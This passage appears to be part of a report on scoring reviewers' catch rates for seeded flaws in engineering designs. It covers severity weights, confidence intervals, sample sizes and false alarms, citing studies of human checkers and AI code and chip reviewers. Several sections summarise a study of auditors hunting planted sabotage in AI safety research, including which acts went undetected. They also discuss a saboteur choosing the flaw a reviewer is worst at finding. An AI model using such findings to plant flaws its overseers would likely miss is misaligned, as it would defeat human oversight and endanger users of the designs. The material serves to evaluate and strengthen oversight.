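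The car industry's official guidance has moved to a lookup table. AIAG (2019), an American car industry body, announced "action priority" tables as the replacement for the RPN in its joint handbook with its German counterpart, and VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) lists the same change. SAE International (2021) added the method to its own FMEA standard. According to Quality Digest, the table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. It returns a high, medium or low priority for each combination of ranks. These priorities are enough to organise a list of repairs, but they are still ranks, so evaluators can't use them as weights without deciding how many medium priorities equal one high priority.

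### Weights from cost

Quality inspectors in the telephone industry were weighting defects by seriousness almost a century ago. Dodge (1928), in *A Method of Rating Manufactured Product*, argued that the percentage of sound parts was a poor measure for complex products because defects are not equally serious. He gave each defect a number of demerits and rated the product by its demerits per unit inspected.

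| Dodge's class | What the defect does | Demerits |
|---|---|---|
| A, very serious | Surely causes a failure that is hard to correct on the spot, or may injure someone or damage property | 100 |
| B, serious | Probably causes such a failure, or surely causes lesser trouble or extra maintenance | 60 |
| C, moderately serious | Possibly causes a failure, or probably causes lesser trouble | 25 |
| D, not serious | Causes no failure; a small fault of appearance or finish | 5 |

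Dodge wanted the weights to reflect the loss from using a defective unit. He thought engineers generally couldn't determine exact costs but could estimate relative ones from experience, complaints and knowledge of service conditions. He also let the weight depend on how far a part was outside its limits. A condenser slightly outside its permitted capacity was a class B defect, and one well outside was class A. The same refinement would suit a seeded flaw in a dimension, where errors of 2 mm and 200 mm may have very different consequences.

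Demerits rate a product, but they can also be used to estimate a weighted catch rate, which rates the people who inspect it. In one of Dodge's examples, a first group of inspectors checked every unit, and a second inspector then looked for the same defects in a sample of the units that had passed. If the first group found 9 demerits per unit and the second inspector found 1 more per unit, the first inspection's weighted catch rate would be roughly 9/10, or 90%, provided that the second inspector missed nothing. Evaluators who seed the flaws themselves don't need that assumption, because they know the total.

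Dodge's classes have an advantage over the aviation ones because they account for how likely a defect is to cause trouble as well as how bad the trouble would be. But their top class is much too broad for engineering designs, since it gives 100 demerits both to a telephone transmitter without its carbon and to a defect that could injure someone. With his four weights applied to the example's four classes, A scores 58% and B 73%. His weight for the worst defects is 20 times his weight for the mildest, which may have been about right for telephone parts, but the losses from a collapsed bridge and a misprinted callout differ by far more.

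Evaluators who can estimate losses in money can use each flaw's expected loss as its weight instead of using severity classes. This is the most defensible method in principle, since money has a true zero and the weights can differ within a class. Suppose three catastrophic flaws have expected losses of $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, and a reviewer catches the first two. The catch rate for the class is 67%, but the reviewer has removed only about 10% of the expected loss.

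If the estimates are too rough for that, the US military scale offers some support for tenfold steps, because each of its dollar thresholds is ten times the previous one. But the thresholds don't account for the chance that a flaw leads to an accident. The top category also has no upper limit, so a weight of 1,000 may be far too low for some catastrophic flaws.

Weighting flaws by money also requires a price for deaths and injuries. One of Wheeler's readers, who wanted to replace the RPN with an estimated cost, suggested a very large penalty for any threat to life. A large enough penalty makes flaws that don't threaten life irrelevant to the score, much as hundredfold steps do. It seems better to state the figure used for a death, then repeat the calculation with figures several times higher and lower.

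### Weights from aviation's limits

The FAA's limits on failure probability can also be used to derive weights. Each severity class above minor has a limit one hundredth of that for the class below it. If regulators were willing to accept the same expected harm (harm multiplied by probability) from a condition in any class, a condition that has to be a hundred times rarer would be a hundred times worse. On that assumption, the inverses of the limits give weights in the ratio 1 : 100 : 10,000 : 1,000,000, the same hundredfold steps as in the example.

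That assumption is doubtful. Regulators got the limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic conditions by dividing an accident target among a hundred such conditions, not by deciding that a crash is a million times as bad as a slight increase in the crew's workload. If they had divided the target among ten conditions, the limit would have been 10⁻⁸ and the top weight would fall by a factor of ten, even though a crash would be just as bad. Regulators may also want the expected harm from disasters to be lower than the expected harm from nuisances, in which case the inverse of the limits exaggerates how much worse disasters are.

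The aviation weights are still useful as an extreme case. If a reviewer scores well under both tenfold and hundredfold steps, the exact steepness of the scale probably doesn't matter much.

### Weights for whole categories of defect

Haurum and Moeslund (2021) used economic weights to test AI systems in *Sewer-ML*. They collected 1.3 million images from inspection videos of Danish sewer pipes and tested how well image-recognition models identified 17 types of defect or feature. Danish inspection professionals had already given each type a point score for its economic consequences. Haurum and Moeslund divided each score by the largest, so cracks, breaks and collapses, which count as one type, have a weight of 1, displaced joints 0.64 and settled deposits 0.08.

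The weights showed that the two types with the highest economic impact were among those the best system identified least well, which an average might have hidden. One type includes collapses, and the other is for cuts made to reopen side connections. Haurum and Moeslund concluded that improving detection of these two should be the main priority. The weights are still fairly coarse, since a crack counts as much as a collapse.

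Haurum and Moeslund's formula also differs from the severity-weighted catch rate. They calculate a score for each type of defect and take a weighted average of those scores, so the number of defects of each type has no direct effect. Their collection has about 356,000 images with displaced joints and 5,600 with the cuts. Adding up weights image by image would give the joints about 45 times as much influence as the cuts, whereas averaging over types gives the cuts 1.4 times as much influence as the joints.

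The difference is large enough to reverse the comparison of reviewers A and B. If evaluators average the four class catch rates using weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, A scores 40% and B 82%. With the same weights applied flaw by flaw, A leads by 71% to 65%.

Averaging over classes keeps the score from depending on how many flaws of each class evaluators choose to seed, and they may well include 60 minor ones because minor flaws are easy to invent. Adding up flaw by flaw gives the share of expected loss that the review removed from this set of designs. That share is easier to interpret, but it is only as realistic as the mix of flaws. Past projects might supply a realistic mix of honest errors, but there is no such record for sabotage, so evaluators should at least say which method they used and publish the number of flaws in each class.

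### Weighting misses against false alarms

Scores called F2 or F3 sound as if they might do the same job as severity weights. They come from a family called F-beta, which combines the catch rate, or recall, with precision, the share of flagged items that really are flawed. With P for precision and R for recall,

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

Counting the outcomes makes the role of β clearer. If TP is the number of flaws caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms, the same score is

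F_β = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

In F1, a missed flaw and a false alarm count equally in the denominator. In F3, each missed flaw counts as much as nine false alarms. In both scores, all missed flaws count the same, however serious they are.

Pellew and Raza use F3 as their main score because an attacker may need only one undetected weakness, while a false alarm mostly wastes an analyst's time. They ran 15 scanners on 26 deliberately vulnerable programs containing 676 weaknesses. Kolega.Dev, which Pellew and Raza's own company makes, came first on F3 with 73.0. It caught 81% of the weaknesses, but only 39% of what it flagged was real. It came sixth on F1 with 52.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 60.9. Pellew and Raza disclose their interest and have published their data, so anyone can recalculate the ranking with a different β. They also label each weakness as critical,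 high, medium or low, and break down the results by severity. The F3 score doesn't use these labels, so missing a low-severity weakness lowers a scanner's score as much as missing a critical one.

Reviewers A and B show why a larger β can't replace severity weights. If each also raises 20 false alarms, A's precision and recall are both 80%, so A scores 80% for any β. B scores 65% on F1 and 59% on F3, and its score falls towards its unweighted catch rate of 58% as β rises. A scores higher than B at every β, even though A missed every catastrophic flaw.

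A test can use both kinds of weighting. Haurum and Moeslund calculate F2 for each type of defect, reasoning that a person will check any reported defect before a utility pays for repairs, and then apply the economic weights. They also report a score for recognising normal pipes, so that a model can't do well by reporting defects everywhere. This precaution was justified, because one model whose first stage predicted a defect in every image still scored 42% on the weighted F2, against 55% for the best system. On normal pipes, that model scored below 4% and the best system scored 91%.

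Scoring severity and false alarms separately seems clearer for design reviews. A combined score can fall because the reviewer missed something dangerous or because they flagged too many sound drawings, and these problems need different remedies.

### Reporting the results

The catch rate for each severity class, along with the number of flaws in that class, is the most useful result to publish. Reviewer A's demerit score was 46%, but a reviewer who catches about half the flaws in every class could get the same score. Readers need the class results to see that A caught none of the three catastrophic flaws.

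Evaluators can then report weighted scores beside the results for each severity class. A sensible selection would be the plain catch rate, a score whose weights rise tenfold from one class to the next, another whose weights rise hundredfold and, where estimates exist, a score weighted by expected financial loss. Evaluators should choose the weights before the review starts, because afterwards they could easily find a set that favours the reviewer they prefer. Publishing the outcome for each flaw would let readers who judge severity differently calculate their own scores.

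Sometimes a comparison doesn't need exact weights. If one reviewer catches at least as many flaws as another in every class, no set of positive weights can put that reviewer behind. A less demanding test uses only the order of the classes. Evaluators count each reviewer's catches from the most severe class downwards:

| Flaws caught | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 0 | 3 |
| Hazardous or worse | 6 | 13 |
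| Major or worse | 26 | 28 |
| All | 80 | 58 |

A reviewer who leads on every line has the higher score under any positive weights that stay level or rise with severity, because evaluators can build such weights in steps. They give every flaw the minor weight, then add the extra weight of a major flaw to everything major or worse, and so on. B leads on the first three lines and A on the last, so the order of the classes alone doesn't determine who scores higher. If B had caught 23 more minor flaws, B would lead on every line, and the choice among such weights would no longer affect the ranking.

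When the order alone isn't enough, evaluators can report the step between classes at which the ranking changes, which is about 1.86 for A and B. A reader then only has to judge whether a flaw in each class is more than about twice as serious as one in the class below, such as a hazardous flaw compared with a major one. All these scores average over a mix of flaws that the evaluators chose, but a saboteur may pick the one flaw that a reviewer is worst at finding. "When the designer chooses the flaw" covers scoring for that worst case.

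## What reviewers catch, by severity

Severity weights change a reviewer's score only if the reviewer catches severe and minor flaws at different rates. Someone who finds 60% of the flaws in every class scores 60% whatever the weights. Of reviewers A and B, the invented pair in "Turning severity into weights", one is better at catching severe flaws and the other at catching minor ones. Either pattern could occur in practice. A severe flaw may produce a result so unexpected that engineers notice it at once, or reviewers may miss it because it lies in an assumption they all share. The few relevant experiments suggest that severe flaws are somewhat easier to find, but the evidence is thin and one result suggests the opposite.

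### Structural engineers checking calculations

Much of the engineering evidence comes from Australian studies in the 1980s. *Checking Models in Structural Design* (Stewart and Melchers, 1989) describes three kinds of check. In self-checking, designers review their own work. In independent detailed checking, another engineer works through the calculations. In overview checking, an engineer judges whether a finished design looks adequate.

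Researchers studied independent checking by planting several errors in wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame and asking practising structural engineers to check the calculations. The Ship Structure Committee's *Role of Human Error in Design, Construction, and Reliability of Marine Structures* (1994), a review for North American maritime agencies, gives the main results. Larger errors were easier to find. The catch rate was between 60% and 80% for errors of 200%, which presumably means figures three times the correct ones.

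The catch rate also rose with time, along an S-shaped curve. Checkers found little at first, while they were working out how the design was meant to behave. They then found many errors as they went through the steps, and after that they found fewer and fewer new ones. The catch rate reached about 80% after 30 to 40 minutes for a short set of calculations, so it is a poor guide to how long a package of several hundred sheets would need.

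The size of an error in a calculation is only a rough guide to its severity. Tripling a small load may not change the size of any beam, while a 20% error in the largest load could use up much of a column's safety margin. The researchers also compared detection with each error's effect on the design, which is closer to severity, but the 60% to 80% figure is for the size of the error itself.

Self-checking gave the opposite result, with designers finding small errors much more often than large ones. They rarely caught misconceptions or oversights, apparently because they seldom doubted a decision once they had made it. Stewart and Melchers explain that these data came from undergraduates reassessing their own examination answers, so experienced engineers might do better. The result could still matter for AI-made designs, because a second copy of the same model may share the first copy's misconceptions,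 and its review could then be more like self-checking than an independent check.

The Ship Structure Committee reports that checking was more than ten times less effective at finding omissions than at finding mistakes in work that had been done. If that ratio applied where checkers caught 80% of such mistakes, they would find fewer than 8% of omissions. The same review quotes D. E. Allen, who wrote in 1984 that most design errors behind structural failures, leaving aside deterioration, came from misconceptions or from not considering how the structure would behave. A reviewer could therefore catch most wrong numbers and still miss many of the errors that cause structures to fail.

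For the overview check, 105 practising engineers judged 11 simple beams, each with a different arrangement of loads. More experienced engineers were no better at judging whether a beam was safe, but once they had judged it safe, they were better at telling whether it was larger than necessary. An oversized beam mostly wastes material, so in this test experience helped only with the less severe kind of flaw. Experienced engineers would therefore have scored higher on an unweighted catch rate, but weighting it steeply by severity would have removed most of that advantage.

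All of these results come from small exercises, and *Checking Models in Structural Design* calls its data limited and its findings preliminary. The results also date from a time when engineers did more of the work by hand.

### An offshore platform example

The Ship Structure Committee also works through an example in which the chance of detecting an error depends explicitly on its severity. The detection rates are illustrative expert judgements, not evidence of what reviewers catch, but the example shows how much a severity-weighted catch rate can differ from an unweighted one when severe errors are easier to find.

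A lead engineer, an engineering manager and a constructor check the design of an offshore platform in turn. "Gross" errors are those that nobody would dispute once they saw them, while errors of judgement are open to argument. In the last column, which combines the others, an error counts as caught only if someone also corrects it.

| Error | Lead engineer finds it | Manager finds it | Constructor finds it | Correction succeeds once found | Found and corrected |
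|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, high severity | 45% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 87% |
| Gross, low severity | 20% | 65% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Judgement, high severity | 20% | 50% | 10% | 60% | 38% |
| Judgement, low severity | 5% | 30% | 1% | 20% | 7% |

A fifth of the errors in the platform's foundation are high-severity, and four-fifths are errors of judgement. The three checks together remove 48% of the high-severity errors and 15% of the low-severity ones, for a plain catch rate of 22%.

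The example also puts the foundation's annual chance of failure at 0.0035% for a sound design, 0.035% with a low-severity error and 3.5% with a high-severity one. A high-severity error therefore adds about 111 times as much risk as a low-severity one. Weighting each error by the risk it adds gives a catch rate of 47%, more than double the unweighted rate. High-severity errors largely determine the weighted rate even though they are a minority, and the two rates differ only because of the assumption that reviewers find high-severity errors more easily.

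Finding an error reduces risk only if a colleague accepts the correction. Reviewers find 64% of the high-severity errors of judgement, but in the example someone corrects only 60% of those. A seeded-flaw test that measured only detection would overstate how much risk the review removes.

### A mistake nobody expected

Savoie and Frey (2011), in *Detecting mistakes in engineering models*, tested engineers who had no reason to look for a flaw. They planted one mistake in a model of an engineering system and asked the engineers to use the model to improve the system's performance. Afterwards, they debriefed the engineers to find out who had noticed the mistake.

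Half the engineers changed one design setting at a time, and 14 of 27 (52%) identified the mistake. The other half followed a fractional factorial plan, which changes several settings at once in a chosen subset of the possible combinations, and 1 of 27 (4%) identified it. Knowledge of the subject helped, but less than the method did. In video recordings, the groups also differed in how often engineers looked surprised by the model's output. A likely explanation is that an odd result is easier to recognise when only one setting has changed.

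The experiment found that the catch rate for the same flaw can be 4% or 52%, depending on how people work. Evaluators who compare two classes of flaw should therefore use the same working method for both, or they may mistake a difference in method for a difference in severity. The experiment had only one planted mistake, so it can't show whether severity affects detection. Reviewers who know they are looking for flaws would probably catch the flaw more often than either group.

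### Major and minor acts of sabotage

Shenoy and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of severe and minor planted flaws, although the subject was AI safety research. Their 25 auditors carried out 104 audits of up to 90 minutes each. The auditors could use AI assistants, rerun code and do their own experiments with unlimited computing. They knew each project had an even chance of being sabotaged, and they could make five guesses at what was wrong.

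The researchers classed 17 of the 33 acts of sabotage as major, meaning that the flaw would seriously distort the main conclusion if no one corrected it. The other 16 had minor effects, such as wasting some of the budget or weakening a secondary result.

| | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| Acts of sabotage | 17 | 16 |
| Average full catch rate in one human audit | 21.1% | 13.4% |
| Fully identified by at least one human auditor | 8 | 6 |
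| Fully identified by at least one human or AI auditor | 12 | 8 |

The auditors did somewhat better on the major acts in every row, but the differences are small given how few acts there were. At least one person identified 8 of the 17 major acts (95% interval 23% to 72%) and 6 of the 16 minor acts (15% to 65%). The instructions to disregard small errors may also account for some of the gap, since an auditor might have noticed a minor act and decided not to report it.

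Weighting makes little difference because the catch rates for major and minor acts are close. Counting each major act three times as much as a minor one raises the full catch rate from 17.4% to 19.3%. A ratio of ten raises it to 20.4%, and no ratio could raise it above 21.1%. The study uses the three-to-one weighting in a secondary analysis that gives half credit for partial diagnoses and covers most of the sabotaged projects. In that analysis, the human auditors averaged 24.7% and nine AI auditors averaged 27.0%. Shenoy and colleagues don't derive the ratio of three from any estimate of loss, so it is best read as a rough judgment that major acts matter more.

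The best AI auditors probably did better than the human auditors. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 31.8% of the acts of sabotage on average and GPT-6 Astra 25.8%, without being able to run experiments. However, the uncertainty is large enough that the true differences from human auditors could be zero. Combining several audits of the same project found more sabotage than a single audit. With half credit for partial diagnoses, a single human audit scored 21.9%, the best results from two audits together scored 33.9%, and those from all the human audits of each project scored 47.0%. These combined scores assume that somebody could tell the right diagnoses from the wrong ones.

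A separate measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), describes how well auditors could tell that a project was sabotaged at all. The curve plots the catch rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold for flagging a project falls. The area under it equals the chance that an audit of a sabotaged project produces a higher suspicion score than an audit of an honest one, with ties counting as half. The 59% given earlier is therefore an AUROC of 0.59 after 90 minutes. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would achieve 0.5.

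The auditors' AUROC was 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77), so they may have done no better than chance. AUROC also does not account for severity. An auditor who grows suspicious because of a trivial flaw gets the same credit as one who finds the flaw that overturns the result, so evaluators also need the catch rate for each severity class.

### Severe bugs in software

In software, AI reviewers appear to catch severe bugs more often than minor ones. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 174 real defects from established open-source programs. For each defect, an AI reviewer examined the code change that had introduced it, without knowing where the bug was. The reviewers were GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, both of which newer models have overtaken. Each model reviewed the code either in one pass or in several, and in the latter case it was told to look again for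 anything it had missed.

The catch rate ranged from 18% for GPT-5-mini in one pass to 33% for GPT-5.2 with repeated passes. In all four set-ups, the reviewers caught high-severity defects clearly more often than medium-severity ones, and low-severity defects least often. They did best on defects that affected speed or reliability, and found none of the memory faults, which usually show up only when a program runs.

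The comparison by severity calls for caution, partly because only 12 of the 174 defects were of low severity. If a reviewer caught 2 of the 12, its true catch rate for that class could be anywhere from 2% to 48%. The severity labels may also be skewed, because a language model assigned them from a description of each bug and the code that fixed it. The model may have been more likely to label a bug severe when the consequences were obvious from the text, and a reviewer might find such bugs easier to spot for the same reason.

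The choice of defects is also unusual, because developers had accepted every one of these changes and repaired the bug later. The collection therefore leaves out any bug that the original reviewers stopped. If human reviewers are good at stopping severe bugs, the severe ones that remain would be unusually hard to catch. Pereira and colleagues also removed bugs that a language model classified as not preventable by careful review, which makes the remaining set easier to catch.

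### From code and research to physical designs

The main reason for caution in applying these results to engineering is that severity and visibility may be less closely related there. A bug that crashes a program, or sabotage that reverses an experiment's conclusion, has a large effect on something the reviewer can examine. In a physical design, much of a flaw's severity depends on facts outside the design package. The wrong bolt size is far more dangerous in a crane than in a shelf, yet the two drawings may look equally plausible. A flaw that slowly weakens a joint might not change any of the calculated stresses.

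Engineering reviewers have some advantages over the research auditors. A bridge has to satisfy building codes, and engineers can often check a load or a deflection by an independent method. Shenoy and colleagues' projects were new research questions with no established answer to compare against.

The tests also differ in what reviewers expected. The research auditors knew that about half the projects were sabotaged, which would make most people more suspicious than they are at work. Planted flaws may also be easier to catch than natural ones, as "False alarms on sound designs" discusses. It seems reasonable to conclude from these studies that severe flaws are often somewhat easier to find, but that reviewers still miss many of them. The percentages shouldn't be used in a safety calculation for a bridge or a turbine, which requires a new test with a larger number of severe flaws than one might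 expect.

### What three out of three can show

Reviewer B caught all three catastrophic flaws in the invented example, a catch rate of 100%. A reviewer with a much lower true catch rate could have done the same by luck. If the true rate is p and the three outcomes are independent, the chance of catching all three is p³, which is one in eight when p is 50%.

The limits of an exact 95% confidence interval come from this calculation. The lower limit is the true rate at which a result this good or better would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the true rate at which a result this bad or worse would happen 2.5% of the time. For B, p³ = 0.025 gives a lower limit of 29%. The upper limit is 100% because B missed nothing. If evaluators repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

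| Class | Caught by A | 95% interval | Caught by B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54 of 60 | 79% to 96% | 30 of 60 | 37% to 63% |
| Major | 20 of 25 | 59% to 93% | 15 of 25 | 39% to 79% |
| Hazardous | 6 of 12 | 21% to 79% | 10 of 12 | 52% to 98% |
| Catastrophic | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |

The intervals get wider as the flaws get more severe, which is the opposite of what a safety test should provide. They show a clear difference between the reviewers only for minor flaws. For catastrophic flaws, a true rate of 50% is compatible with both results. Comparing the reviewers flaw by flaw doesn't help much either. If they were equally good, and each of the three flaws caught by only one of them was equally likely to be caught by either, B would catch all three one time in eight.

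Evaluators also need to be careful with the bootstrap, a common method that estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed results. Every draw from B's three catches is a catch, so a bootstrap within that class would give a rate of 100% with no uncertainty. The exact interval avoids this problem.

### How weights shrink a sample

With steep weights, this uncertainty carries over into the overall score. B scored 93% when each severity class was weighted ten times as heavily as the one below it. If B's true catch rate for catastrophic flaws were 29% and its rates for the other classes were as observed, its expected score would be 46%.

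The effective sample size is a convenient summary of the problem. It is the number of equally weighted flaws that would give a score about as precise as the weighted one. For weights wᵢ,

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The formula comes from the variance of the weighted catch rate. If each flaw has the same chance p of being caught, independently of the others, that variance is p(1 − p) Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)². For n flaws with equal weights, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size.

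With tenfold steps, the example's 100 flaws have a total weight of 4,510, and their squared weights add up to 3,122,560. The effective sample is 4,510² / 3,122,560, or about 6.5. The other sets of weights give:

| Scheme | Weights, from minor to catastrophic | Effective sample from 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100 |
| Class numbers | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 79 |
| Demerits | 1, 10, 50, 100 | 23 |
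| Tenfold steps | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 6.5 |
| Hundredfold steps | 1, 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 | 3.2 |

For a reviewer who truly catches 80% of flaws in every class, the unweighted score would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. The typical error is about 16 points with weights that rise tenfold from one severity class to the next, and about 22 with weights that rise a hundredfold. Adding another hundred minor flaws to the test would reduce the error only to about 15 points with tenfold weights and would not change it with hundredfold weights.

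Weighting flaws by financial loss can shrink the effective sample size further, because losses also vary within a severity class. The three catastrophic flaws in the earlier example, with expected losses of $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, have an effective sample size of 1.2.

The formula is only a guide, since catch rates usually differ between classes. It is mainly useful as a warning before the test. Evaluators who calculate the effective sample while choosing flaws can still add severe ones.

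### How many flaws a test needs

Suppose a company wants evidence that its reviewers catch more than 95% of catastrophic flaws. The simplest test is to seed n such flaws and require the reviewers to catch them all. A review with a true catch rate of exactly 95% would pass with probability 0.95ⁿ, so keeping that probability to 5% or less requires at least 59 flaws.

In general, showing a catch rate above r with 95% confidence and no misses requires n of at least ln(0.05) / ln(r), rounded up. A test can allow a miss if it has more flaws:

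| Catch rate to show | Flaws needed with no miss | Flaws needed with one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

These figures put the whole 5% risk of error on one side, because the company only wants to know whether the rate is high enough. On the same basis, B's three catches would show a rate above 37% instead of 29%. The evaluators have to fix the number of flaws and allowed misses in advance. If they add flaws after each disappointing result and stop when the total looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

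Good reviewers can easily fail such a test, since a team with a true catch rate of 99% would miss at least one of 59 flaws about 45% of the time. A larger test that allows one or two misses is fairer but takes longer. At 90 minutes per review, 59 designs with one flaw each take about 89 hours, before counting the sound designs needed to measure false alarms. Showing a rate above 99% takes about 450 hours on the same assumptions, and real packages would need far longer than 90 minutes. Most organisations therefore probably can't run a seeded test large enough to support a claim that they catch 99% of catastrophic design flaws.

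### Sampling by class

Evaluators can get much more from the same number of flaws by choosing how many to seed in each class. Survey researchers call this stratified sampling. The test doesn't need to contain flaws in the proportions that evaluators expect in real work, because they can measure the catch rate in each class separately and then combine the rates:

severity-weighted catch rate = Σ Wₕ pₕ

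Here pₕ is the catch rate in class h, and Wₕ is that class's share of the total weight in the mix of flaws the score should represent. If weights rise tenfold from each class to the next, the example's mix of 60 minor, 25 major, 12 hazardous and 3 catastrophic flaws gives shares of about 1%, 6%, 27% and 67%.

A test that seeded 100 flaws in roughly those proportions would have 67 catastrophic flaws and only one minor flaw. If catch rates are similar across classes, its effective sample size would be about 100, compared with 6.5 for the original selection. Most evaluators would want to learn more about minor flaws than they could from one case. Seeding 10 minor, 15 major, 25 hazardous and 50 catastrophic flaws would still give an effective sample size of about 84, and each class would have enough flaws for a rough estimate of its catch rate.

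The reference mix is still an assumption, since nobody knows the real mix for sabotage. Stratified sampling keeps that assumption separate from the measurements, so anyone who thinks catastrophic flaws deserve a larger share can change Wₕ and recalculate without another test.

The hard part is finding 50 catastrophic flaws worth testing. Fifty versions of one undersized column would mostly show whether reviewers check columns. The flaws need to cover different disciplines, parts of the design and ways of failing, including omissions, which the Australian checkers found so hard to catch. When losses vary widely within the top class, it also makes sense to divide that class by expected loss and sample each part. Reviewers shouldn't know what proportion of designs contain catastrophic flaws, since someone who expects one in every second design will search differently from someone who expects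 one in a thousand.

### Flaws that share a design or a reviewer

All of these calculations assume that each flaw is caught or missed independently, but the outcomes for flaws in the same design are usually correlated. A reviewer who understands the foundation calculations well may catch every flaw in them, and one who runs out of time may miss every flaw on the later sheets. Three flaws in one design therefore provide less information than one flaw in each of three designs.

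If each design contains m flaws, a common approximation for the effective number is

effective number of flaws = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a design are. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the reviewer always catches all the flaws in a design or none. Take 60 flaws spread over 20 designs, three in each. With ρ = 0.3, they are worth about 37 independent flaws. Catching all 60 would then show a catch rate above 92%, whereas 60 independent flaws would show one above 95%.

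Finding one serious flaw can also make a reviewer less likely to find others, because the reviewer may stop looking once the design has to go back anyway. This could have happened in the sabotaged project where most of Shenoy and colleagues' auditors identified one major act and all of them missed the other two, though those two may simply have been harder to find. If finding one flaw does end the search, a test with several flaws per design will understate how often reviewers would catch each flaw on its own.

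Reusing reviewers and flaws causes a similar problem. The 104 research audits covered only 22 projects, which grew out of ten research questions, and some auditors completed as many as ten audits. Shenoy and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole experiments and auditors, which gave the AUROC interval of 0.37 to 0.77. A standard formula that treats all 104 audits as independent would give roughly 0.48 to 0.70, a little over half as wide.

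Adding reviewers doesn't make up for a shortage of flaws. Savoie and Frey's 54 engineers were enough to show a large difference between two methods, but they all worked with the same mistake. Similarly, if 30 people each review B's three catastrophic flaws, evaluators will learn a good deal about those three flaws but little about catastrophic flaws in general. Catch rates can vary widely between flaws. In the research audits, a majority of auditors fully identified two of the 33 acts, while no human auditor identified 16 of them even in part.

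The simplest remedy is to put one severe flaw in each design and use as many different designs as the budget allows. If a design has to contain several, evaluators can apply the exact method to designs instead of flaws, counting a design as a success only if the reviewer caught every severe flaw in it. If reviewers missed nothing in 20 designs, evaluators could conclude that reviewers catch all the severe flaws in more than 86% of such designs. This is a weaker claim than the 95% they would get by treating the 60 flaws as independent, but it doesn't require guessing ρ, which they can't estimate when reviewers miss nothing.

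## False alarms on sound designs

Sabotaged designs are probably rare, so even a modest false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much damage a missed flaw could do.

### What a false alarm costs

The clearest harm from false alarms is wasted expert time, and the best figures on this come from software. At the technology company Tencent, developers inspect every alarm from tools that search code for bugs without running it. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that each inspection takes 10 to 20 minutes. In its data, 328 of 433 alarms were false, so inspecting the false ones would have taken about 55 to 109 hours. Checking an alarm about a physical design could take days.

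A false alarm can also hold up other people's work. Siddiqi, de Weck and colleagues (2011), in *Characterizing the Dynamics of Design Change*, analysed 1,147 design change notices from a BP offshore oil project in Angola. Most notices took less than two weeks to process, but a few took up to six months. While a notice waits, other engineers may keep working from the old design, so a backlog can cause further changes and rework. The notices covered every kind of change, but a notice prompted by a false alarm would join the same queue.

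If nobody realises the alarm is false, engineers may redesign something sound. This is likely to be more expensive late in a project. On the BP project, nearly all the changes that saved money came before fabrication began, and later changes mostly added cost. The redesign may also introduce a real flaw that the original review could not have caught.

People may also stop paying attention to warnings. The literature review *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) found that over two-thirds of its papers named false positives as a recurring problem for developers, who waste hours on them and come to trust the tools less. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, engineers usually set safety alarms to go off at the slightest deviation so that the alarms miss few critical events. Most alarms are then false,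 so operators respond more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect.

The evidence for this effect is mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable, and some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. Even so, the possible loss is large. If engineers follow up only half of a review's flags, chosen without regard to which are true, a catch rate of 75% falls to 37.5% in practice.

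### Chip reviewers that reject correct work

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured missed flaws and false alarms on the same engineering designs. The designs were small digital chip modules written in Verilog, a language that describes how a circuit stores and moves data on each clock tick. Each of the 114 pairs has two modules written to the same specification, one that passes its simulation tests and one that fails them. Of the failing modules, 97 were language models' failed attempts to write the circuit, and engineers inserted faults in the other 17 by hand.

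Twelve models reviewed the modules one at a time, without running them, and judged each one correct or buggy.

| Model | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | Both modules in a pair judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (extended thinking) | 2.6% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 87.7% |
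| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% | 84.2% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% |

Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. In total, they rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. A test with only buggy modules would have ranked GPT-4.1 above Claude Haiku 5.5, although GPT-4.1 rejected more than half of the correct modules.

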